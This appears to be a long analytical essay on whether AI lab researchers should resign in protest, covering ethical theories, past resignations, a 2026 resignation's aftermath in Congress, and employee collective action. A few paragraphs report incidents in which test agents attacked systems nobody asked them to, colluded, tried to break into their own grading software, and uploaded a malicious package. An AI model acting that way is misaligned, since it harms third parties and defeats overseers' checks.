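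Julia Nefsky doubts that expected value solves the problem even when the chances are known. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), her survey of the debate, *Collective Harm and the Inefficacy Problem*, divides the difficult cases into those where an act has an extremely small chance of making a difference and those where it has a chance of making only a very small difference.

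Parfit argued that small chances matter when the stakes are high. In his example, a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, especially if the reactor has many parts that each carry that risk every day.

Cases where each act makes at most a small difference are harder. Kagan's argument requires that some turn of the torturers' switches makes the pain worse, but Nefsky argues that he hasn't shown that any turn must. There may be no precise point at which the greater harm begins, just as there may be no precise number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Kagan's argument has serious gaps but contends that the best theories of vagueness still imply a threshold. Nye also defends using expected consequences, and thinks this approach can handle cases where no precise fact settles whether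 an outcome is harmful.

This problem is probably less serious for extinction, which has a clearer boundary than pain. Suppose that researchers are equally likely to solve alignment at any time from five years before the first superintelligence to five years after it, and that everyone dies if they are late. Delaying superintelligence by four hours would then have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of saving everybody, which is 365,000 lives in expectation.

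Those assumptions are extreme, and the benefit would vanish if another lab got there first or if the departure also delayed alignment by four hours. But they show why a departure shouldn't be dismissed just because the delay it causes is only four hours.

Nefsky has also argued that people can help bring about a result even if their own acts don't decide whether it happens. An act can help if the result is still undecided and might not come about because too few people act. On this view, a researcher has a reason to resign if enough resignations might change the lab, even if their own is unlikely to be decisive. They have no such reason if the lab wouldn't change however many people left. Critics can fairly ask how an act helps if the outcome would have been the same without it.

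### Taking part

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, whether or not their part changes the result. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The fire would have been much the same without any one of them. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no one seems responsible for the raid, although people plainly carried it out.

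Kutz instead looks at what participants intend. Each airman meant to do his part in a joint operation, and that intention connects him to what the group did. A researcher who trains part of a model likewise means to contribute to the whole, so it is no excuse that others would willingly do the same work.

*Complicity* is easier to apply to bombing a city than to building AI, because nobody at a lab intends to cause a catastrophe. A critic would have to argue that gambling with other people's lives is wrong in itself, even if nobody is harmed. The lab's defenders might answer that the gamble is justified because the alternatives are worse. Accountability also doesn't necessarily require resignation. A researcher might instead stay and argue against the gamble, or try to repair some of the damage.

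A later account, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, relies less on shared intentions. It argues that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. A safety researcher who has never wanted to win the race might still be complicit if their job is to make the race acceptable.

Consequentialists object that this concern with one's own part can lead to more deaths. Glover discussed the concern as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's advice to let lies into the world if necessary, but not through oneself. Someone who follows the principle may avoid taking part in wrongdoing while other people suffer as a result. If Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen more villagers die. If a careful researcher resigns and a less careful replacement raises the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, the expected toll is still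 eight deaths.

Glover illustrated the objection with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is using an onion, the only thing a wicked old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off and shouts that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover thought people can be similarly possessive about their own virtue. He still admired the loyalty and horror of killing that might stop someone from shooting a villager, but he warned against confusing admiring a person's character with agreeing about what they should do.

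### A researcher certain to be replaced

Suppose a capability researcher would leave quietly, no colleague would follow, and someone equally able and careful would take over the work the same day. Leaving would then have no effect on the lab, but the views still differ on what the researcher should do.

| Approach | What the researcher should do | Facts that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
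| Expected value, as in Kagan | Leave if they would do more good elsewhere | How careful the replacement is, and whether managers respond to resignations |
| Side effects, as in Glover | Usually leave, if they can find useful work | Their other prospects, and their influence on colleagues |
| Acts in groups, as in Parfit | Consider whether the staff together are doing wrong, and try to persuade them to stop | Whether the lab could replace the whole group |
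| Helping, as in Nefsky | Leave for the sake of changing the lab only if that could contribute to a change | Whether further resignations could still change the lab |
| Integrity, as in Williams | Leave if the work betrays a commitment central to their life | How many lives depend on their staying, and how certainly |
| Complicity, as in Kutz | Stop contributing if the project is wrong, and answer for their past part in it | What the project is likely to cause, and what the researcher knows |

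Disagreements about the last column are mainly factual. Two researchers who both accept Kagan's method may reach opposite conclusions because one expects 50 colleagues to leave and the other expects 20. Better evidence about colleagues or hiring could bring them to agree. But even if everybody knew exactly what the resignation would do, ethical disagreements would remain about whether people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and whether a reckless project is wrong even if it does no harm.

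If a capability researcher has useful work to go to and would be replaced by someone equally careful, most of these approaches favour leaving or at least allow it. They conflict most when the replacement would be less careful. A strict consequentialist would then tell the researcher to stay if the extra danger outweighs the good they could do elsewhere. Someone persuaded by Williams or Kutz could accept the same estimate of the danger and still refuse to do the work.

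## Have public resignations changed what labs do?

Researchers who publicly explain why they resigned usually hope the lab will change. To judge whether a resignation changed what a lab did, we need to know what the researcher asked for, what the lab did next, and whether the lab was already planning to do it. It also helps if someone involved in the decision has said that the resignation influenced them. Without this evidence, it is easy to credit a resignation with whatever came after it.

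Some people resign publicly for reasons other than changing their employer. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, examined the letters and articles in which officials explained why they had left the first Trump administration. Many wanted to avoid taking part in something they thought wrong, to distance themselves from it, or to acknowledge that staying was futile, all of which they could do even if the government didn't change.

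| Who left | What they wanted | What the lab did next | Evidence that the resignation caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company, and more responsible development | Dropped its punitive exit terms | Strong for the exit terms, none for development |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Much more effort on making future models safe | Dissolved his team, then created a safety committee on its board | Some |
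| Steven Adler, OpenAI, announced January 2025 | Candour from labs about the regulation they need | Asked for federal policy to override state AI laws | None |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific | Removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks | None |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Another way to pay for ChatGPT, or independent control over users' data | Continued testing advertisements | None |
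| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Agreements to control the pace, and perhaps a temporary ban on more capable models | Admitted outside evaluators and proposed limits, but kept developing stronger models | Some, mixed with other causes |

Kokotajlo had the clearest success. The publicity plainly hurried OpenAI into dropping its exit terms, though it might have done so eventually anyway. The change was also easy to make, because OpenAI could release former employees from a contract without delaying any model. Almost everything the other leavers wanted would have required it to give up time, money or control.

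### Leike, Sutskever and the superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike jointly led the superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. They announced their departures within hours of each other in May 2024. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) lists both among the insiders who had raised the alarm before Coxon. That is right about Leike but misleading about Sutskever, who said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build human-level AI that was safe and beneficial. He made no public demands, and a month later he helped found a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

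Leike was much more critical. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wanted the company to devote far more of its effort to security, monitoring and alignment for the next generations of models.

OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". Eleven days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee on its board. In the same announcement, it said it had recently begun training its next frontier model.

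The committee may have been partly a response to Leike, since Altman had just conceded his point. But OpenAI had other reasons to announce one. The scandal over exit agreements broke in the same week, and the company was also in a public dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson over a voice that sounded like hers.

OpenAI's promise to give the team 20 per cent of its 2023 computing power is a better test, because Leike had complained directly about computing power. In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would keep the promise. Altman answered in early August that OpenAI would give at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Those efforts could include a lot of work on current products, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, so OpenAI could keep the new promise without giving any more computing power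 to the problem Leike cared about.

His departure may even have weakened that work, since a lab has a convenient time to disband a safety team when its leader leaves. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who took over responsibility for alignment, left for Anthropic in August. OpenAI disbanded another team in October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. That team had advised on how ready the company and the world were for human-level AI.

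Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after publicly criticizing OpenAI and continued similar research there, so the field kept most of his work. He also strengthened a rival that was training its own frontier models, which is good if Anthropic is safer but harmful if it mainly speeds up the race.

### Adler, Sharma and Hitzig

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and that no lab had a solution to alignment. He feared that even a responsible lab would have to speed up if others cut corners, and he hoped labs would be candid about the rules needed to stop this.

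OpenAI moved in roughly the opposite direction. In March it asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws. In April it said in a revised safety framework that it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Adler had described this competitive pressure three months earlier. His resignation neither caused nor prevented either decision.

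Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he led a team that studied safeguards against misuse. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he wrote that staff constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most", and his concerns included bioterrorism. He also wrote about several other global crises and planned to study poetry, but he did not say what he wanted Anthropic to do. Later that month, the company removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. It must have been working on the new policy well before he left, so the same internal pressures may have led to both the policy change and his resignation, but there is no sign that his resignation affected the outcome.

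Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week. News reports often grouped the two resignations, though her complaint had little to do with extinction. According to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*, she left on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a guest essay for *The New York Times*. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had nothing to sell them. Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they had confided.

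She suggested specific alternatives, including charging businesses more to subsidise free access and giving an independent body real authority over the use of personal data. OpenAI had announced the advertising test in January and went ahead with it. Her case suggests that vague demands alone don't explain why labs ignore resignations, because she had offered the company steps it could take, though they would have limited its revenue.

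Hitzig's resignation over advertising is relevant to how labs respond, because advertising is a far easier policy to reverse than the development of frontier models, and OpenAI didn't reverse it. Her resignation isn't further evidence that researchers expect a catastrophe, since someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still object to advertisers learning about a person's divorce.

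### The summer before Coxon resigned

By September 2026, both of Coxon's employers were under pressure over incidents their models had caused. The incidents became public in July, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. A group of agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and they tried to break into the software that graded them.

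Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this misaligned behaviour, not merely an engineering mistake, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

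Both companies said at the time that they were pausing some evaluations while they improved their monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier-model development. Nolan wrote that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated, partly because of a July statement in which lab employees asked for ways to slow automated AI development. These measures all came before Coxon's thread, so they can't have been a response to it.

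The pauses were limited. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI described a mathematical breakthrough to reporters. It also told them that on 28 August, a few days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

### The reaction in Congress

Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views by the next morning. The Associated Press wrote that they had reached that many people, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed Coxon's concerns on 9 September and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

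Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care", the legal term for an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Having to prove this to the government would have been a substantial change for the companies.

Several other proposals gained attention that week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described one bill that would require a "kill switch" so that a person could shut down an AI system, and another, the Frontier Act, for comprehensive regulation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI. They had introduced it in 2025, so the warnings had revived an existing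 proposal.

Their letter to congressional leaders based the case for urgency on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked real systems. On 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups gave a broader explanation in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026). It cited the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts", and asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits. Both letters mention the hacks, but only ARI's mentions the resignations. This is useful evidence about causes because the people who wrote the letters had to choose what would persuade lawmakers.

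The momentum didn't last. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act before its six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections.

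The News International had reported on 12 September that Cruz was already co-sponsoring a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That seems premature, since the two were still negotiating seventeen days later. According to the same article, members of a recent Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and passed none. Given that record, three weeks of serious talks after a resignation is an unusually strong reaction, even though it produced no law.

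### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Besides telling CNN that he broadly agreed with Coxon, Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
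2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators who see only a finished model can miss what went wrong during training, whereas people inside the company can also examine the training process.

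He gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which was Coxon. One was that progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even one or two extra years before models became that capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

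Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both reacted favourably. Karpf was unimpressed by the idea of letting the companies set their own pace, because Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and a slower race might suit the company in front. This objection is weaker against the first step than the second, because evaluators inside Anthropic wouldn't stop a rival from catching up.

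By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also credited the White House with advocating similar steps across the industry in an accord on superintelligence. He proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits.

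At the end of that month, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

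Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but thought perplexity a poor basis for limits because it misses much of what makes a model capable and a lab could manipulate it. Labs that had to keep it above a certain level might also shift effort to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Three months after Coxon resigned, the two companies were discussing the kind of agreement he had wanted, but they had not yet settled on what to measure.

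### How much of this was Coxon's doing?

Amodei was moving towards supporting stricter rules long before the thread. He had said at Davos in January that AI was progressing too fast, according to Semafor, and had called for regulation to force the leading companies to slow down. In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about how slowly political institutions were responding to the technology. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* credited him with accepting that transparency was not enough and that governments should be able to restrict the deployment of dangerous systems.

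Between June and September, he shifted his emphasis from restricting the use of dangerous systems to slowing the improvement of all frontier models. He attributed the change to the July incidents, which are a good explanation. A chief executive has some reason not to credit a former employee who has just called the company irresponsible, so his silence about Coxon doesn't prove that Coxon had no influence. But four days is a short time to reverse a company's strategy and write a long essay about it. METR, the outside evaluator he named, had already investigated the Hugging Face attack in August.

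The thread probably had more influence on when the companies spoke and how many people listened. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published an essay two days earlier, after the same incidents. He was more senior than Coxon, but his warning reached far fewer people. If the incidents alone had been enough to start the panic, his essay might have started it.

Hiscott and Hendrycks write in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) that attention surged after the thread and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown then added to it. This makes it harder to separate the causes of the attention after 12 September. A senator who read about extinction on 15 September might have been responding to Coxon, Amodei's reply, or both.

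OpenAI and Anthropic kept introducing new models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. In October, House Democrats described a pause at OpenAI, which may have been the summer's pause or a new one. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. No company accepted the temporary ban on more capable models that Coxon thought might prove necessary, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law requiring one.

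Even a small effect on the companies' pace would be much larger than the effect of losing Coxon's work. In the earlier example with invented figures, an ordinary researcher's departure delayed a lab by about four hours over two years. If the reaction to the thread delayed each leading lab by a day, that delay would be about six times as long. Nobody has shown that the thread caused such a delay, but the comparison explains why a researcher who is easy to replace might still have a reason to resign publicly.

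### Why people listened this time

The most popular explanation is the shares Coxon gave up. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, an action too expensive to be worthwhile for someone who doesn't mean it. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, posted the same thread and kept the shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after their shares had vested.

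Forfeiting the shares made Coxon more believable, but it doesn't explain how the thread spread. When Mills reported the forfeiture late on 9 September, the first post already had 115 million views, about two-thirds of its count on the 13th. Kokotajlo had also expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024, but his departure attracted a much smaller audience. The sacrifice probably did more to persuade journalists and politicians who were deciding whether to take the story seriously.

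Those journalists also had confirmation from people who still worked at Anthropic. The News International attributed the response in Congress largely to Evan Hubinger's reply, arguing that politicians find it harder to dismiss a warning when senior employees confirm it. Leike had no such support from inside OpenAI in 2024. Altman conceded that there was more to do, but he didn't endorse Leike's account of the company.

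Anthropic's reputation made the story more surprising. Nolan observed that earlier resignations had mostly embarrassed OpenAI, while Anthropic, the lab best known for caution, had largely avoided such embarrassment. When a researcher leaves the company that other worried researchers recommend, readers may reasonably wonder whether any lab is safer.

Other news that week also made the warning easier to believe. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the Thursday before, and its leaders and the head of the chip company Nvidia were openly discussing the arrival of human-level AI. On the day of the thread, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. When Sharma resigned in February, no comparable event illustrated his fears. Also on the day of the thread, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not, which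 gave reporters a direct conflict to write about.

Coxon had also prepared. His interview with *The Wall Street Journal* appeared minutes before the thread, so readers who wondered whether he was genuine could see that a newspaper had spoken to him. The thread was short and plain, whereas Sharma's letter covered so many crises that it is hard to summarise in a headline, beyond saying that the world is in peril.

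All of these conditions occurred together, so nobody can tell how widely the thread would have spread without one of them. A researcher planning to resign can copy the preparation and the plain language and ask colleagues to confirm their account, but can't control whether the colleagues do so or whether a model solves a famous problem the same afternoon.

### The case against Coxon

Critics quickly looked for another explanation for the resignation. Within two days, the conservative website Townhall had published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), under the headline that the story had become "a lot more complicated".

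One complaint is that four months was too short to judge Anthropic. The company's strategy of staying at the frontier was public knowledge when Coxon joined in the spring, so he is unlikely to have learned of it only after he started. He might answer that circumstances changed after he joined. He told Mills that models had become harder to monitor just as the pressure to win increased, and that this combination was his breaking point. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. A newcomer may notice such paranoia more easily than someone used to it.

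Coxon's short time at Anthropic matters most for the claims that rest on his word alone. Hubinger, who had worked there since 2023, and Samuel Marks confirmed what he wrote about their colleagues' fears. Neither endorsed his charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, and Coxon had little experience there to base it on.

Other critics suspect coordination. An interview came out minutes before the thread, a senior colleague endorsed it within two hours, and the chief executive published an essay that weekend. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that "the timing was not subtle" and argued that Anthropic had been selling fear of its own technology since it was founded.

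Coxon evidently coordinated with a newspaper, as people who want an audience usually do. That makes the size of his audience a poor measure of how many people were spontaneously alarmed, but it has no bearing on whether his colleagues are frightened. It would take much more evidence to show that Anthropic arranged the resignation. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives and gave up his own stake. A colleague who agreed with a post could easily write a reply within two hours.

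Trent argues more convincingly that Anthropic benefits from being seen as the company that worries most. It could benefit without planning to. If customers and recruits conclude from Coxon's thread that Anthropic employs unusually conscientious people, his resignation may have strengthened the company he was trying to restrain. The same could happen after any sincere resignation from a lab with a reputation for caution, and a researcher can't prevent it by choosing their words more carefully.

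### What happened to officials who resigned in protest

Resigning in public protest used to be rare among senior American officials. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck, covers the resignations of 389 top federal officials over most of the twentieth century up to then. Only 34 of them, or about 9 per cent, protested publicly when they left. The rest went quietly, often with a warm letter to the president, even when they strongly objected to what the government was doing.

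Weisband and Franck thought officials left silently mainly because their culture valued loyalty to the team above loyalty to conscience. Those who left silently could expect good jobs and perhaps another appointment. Those who spoke out rarely got a comparable post again, since the next president also wanted people who would keep disagreements private.

In Britain, nearly 54 per cent of the ministers who resigned went public with their objections, and about 45 per cent of those later returned to an equivalent or higher post. Ministers there usually kept their seats in Parliament, where they had an audience, allies and a chance to outlast the prime minister they had opposed. Weisband and Franck concluded that people are more likely to speak out where doing so doesn't end their careers.

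American officials seem to have become more willing to resign in protest. Clark counted more than a hundred who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the government ethics campaign group CREW, found another 72 early in the second. Neither figure is directly comparable with Weisband and Franck's 34, which covers only the most senior posts, because the later counts include many lower-ranking officials.

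AI researchers who criticise their employers are in a position closer to that of the British ministers. Leike had a new job at a leading lab within a fortnight. Kokotajlo founded a forecasting group, and Adler became a well-known independent writer on AI safety. An engineer without their prominence might find it harder, but researchers with rare skills can usually find paid work. If Weisband and Franck were right about careers, fear of never working again should keep fewer AI researchers silent than it did American officials. Resigning can still cost researchers their unvested shares, which a rival may not replace in full.

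Clark also discusses a warning by the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes against resigning in anticipation of abuses. Wittes expected a resignation over a specific abuse to do more to rally public opinion against it. Coxon's case doesn't fit that advice well, because he described no particular misconduct and still drew a far larger audience than anyone before him. But the advice fits what the labs did afterwards better. OpenAI deleted the contract terms Kokotajlo objected to, which were specific enough for reporters to print and for the company to remove.

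## Does acting together achieve more than acting alone?

Researchers who resigned alone have rarely persuaded a lab to give up time, money or control. Employees acting together should have more bargaining power, because a lab that can replace one person within months would struggle to replace several hundred. Staff at Google, OpenAI and other companies have tested this several times since 2018.

| Action | Size | Demand | Threat | Result |
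|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven letter, Google, 2018 | About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of staff | Drop a Pentagon contract and never build technology for war | None, though about a dozen people resigned | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons, then removed the pledge in 2025 |
| Letter to OpenAI's board, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Reinstate Sam Altman and resign | Move to Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the board left |
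| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI, 2026 | Nearly 1,000 people | Refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | None | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| Google DeepMind union drive, UK, 2026 | Would cover 1,000–1,200 staff | Recognition, and a right to refuse some military work | None so far | Google declined, and staff expect a ballot |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, several labs, 2026 | More than 1,300 people | US support for tools that could slow AI development | None | Endorsements from two labs, but no binding limits |

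### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After Google employees learned in early 2018 that their company was working on it, about 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to withdraw. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

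The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, about 45 minutes of revenue for Google's parent company in 2017. Internal emails reportedly suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year, but even that would have been less than a day's revenue. Google had more to lose from a reputation that put off the researchers it wanted to hire.

The protest had much less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its executives explained the change partly by international competition over AI and the need for democracies to lead. By May 2026, Google had also signed a classified agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to The Next Web, and had dismissed the leaders of the ethics team it built after Maven.

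Google could delete the pledge because it was only company policy. Employees had won it, but someone had to keep defending it, and some of the organisers had left long before 2025. A contract giving staff the right to refuse weapons work would have been harder to withdraw.

### The letter that brought Altman back

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and then resign. If the directors refused, the employees wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft unit that Altman was to lead. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would return.

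Microsoft had made the employees' threat to leave believable by offering them all jobs, so they could go without losing their income or their colleagues. Investors wanted Altman back, and employees also had a financial reason to want his return. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might well have collapsed if most of the staff had left.

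The threat was probably partly a bluff. Business Insider later reported that many employees didn't want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. But the directors couldn't safely test the threat, because if they were wrong, they would have lost almost all their employees.

When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, they had job offers from Microsoft and support from investors. A campaign to slow AI would have neither. Its organisers would also have to consider where people went after resigning, because OpenAI's staff would have continued much the same research at a larger company if they had carried out their threat.

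### Letters and a union over military AI

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit used the company's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A group of employees had campaigned against Microsoft's Israeli military contracts for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of the campaigners. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting for its decision and kept other work for Israel's defence ministry, so the employees' influence is hard to judge.

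Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses. The Decoder counted about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI early on. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 in total by March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly 1,000.

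The letter's signatories accused officials of making each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they argued, in a passage quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. They were trying to remove pluralistic ignorance between the two companies.

The letter didn't work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. Hvylya, summarising an article in *The Atlantic*, dates the letter to after that announcement, but Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) shows that it was already public while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, so Altman could have taken it into account. OpenAI said its agreement respected the same two limits, and after more criticism it tightened the wording on domestic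 surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the controversy.

The employees knew more about each other's views, but they had no say in the negotiations and hadn't threatened to do anything if their leaders signed. The risks of refusing were also clear, and much greater than with Maven, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

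Staff at Google DeepMind's British offices have sought more lasting influence. In April, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98 per cent in favour of asking Google to recognise their union and another, Unite. Only union members voted, according to Computer Weekly, so the result shows almost nothing about their colleagues' views. Google told Fortune (2026) that staff in general had held no vote.

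Google declined in May to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", but offered mediated talks (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). Employees felt that managers didn't take them seriously in the meetings that followed. On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout.

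On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that staff expected to vote soon. The organisers hope more than half of the 1,200 employees will take part. Besides recognition, they want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that lets armies automate killing.

Winning the ballot wouldn't give them that right. British law would then oblige Google to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, but Google could decline to discuss anything else. A demand for the right to refuse certain work does at least concern people's jobs, though, and British law protects strikes over working conditions far more than strikes over an employer's choice of customers. The organisers may therefore get further by seeking limits on the work DeepMind's staff must do than by trying to restrict Google's sales.

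### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint action over AI development itself was *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of several labs published on 28 July 2026. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said governments and companies might need a way to gain time, but competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

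An open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI development had 1,134 signatures from AI staff on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Two days later it had 1,273 verified names, from companies that included xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral (Le360, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

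Two chief executives signed, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. So did three chief scientists, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and John Schulman of Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg also signed.

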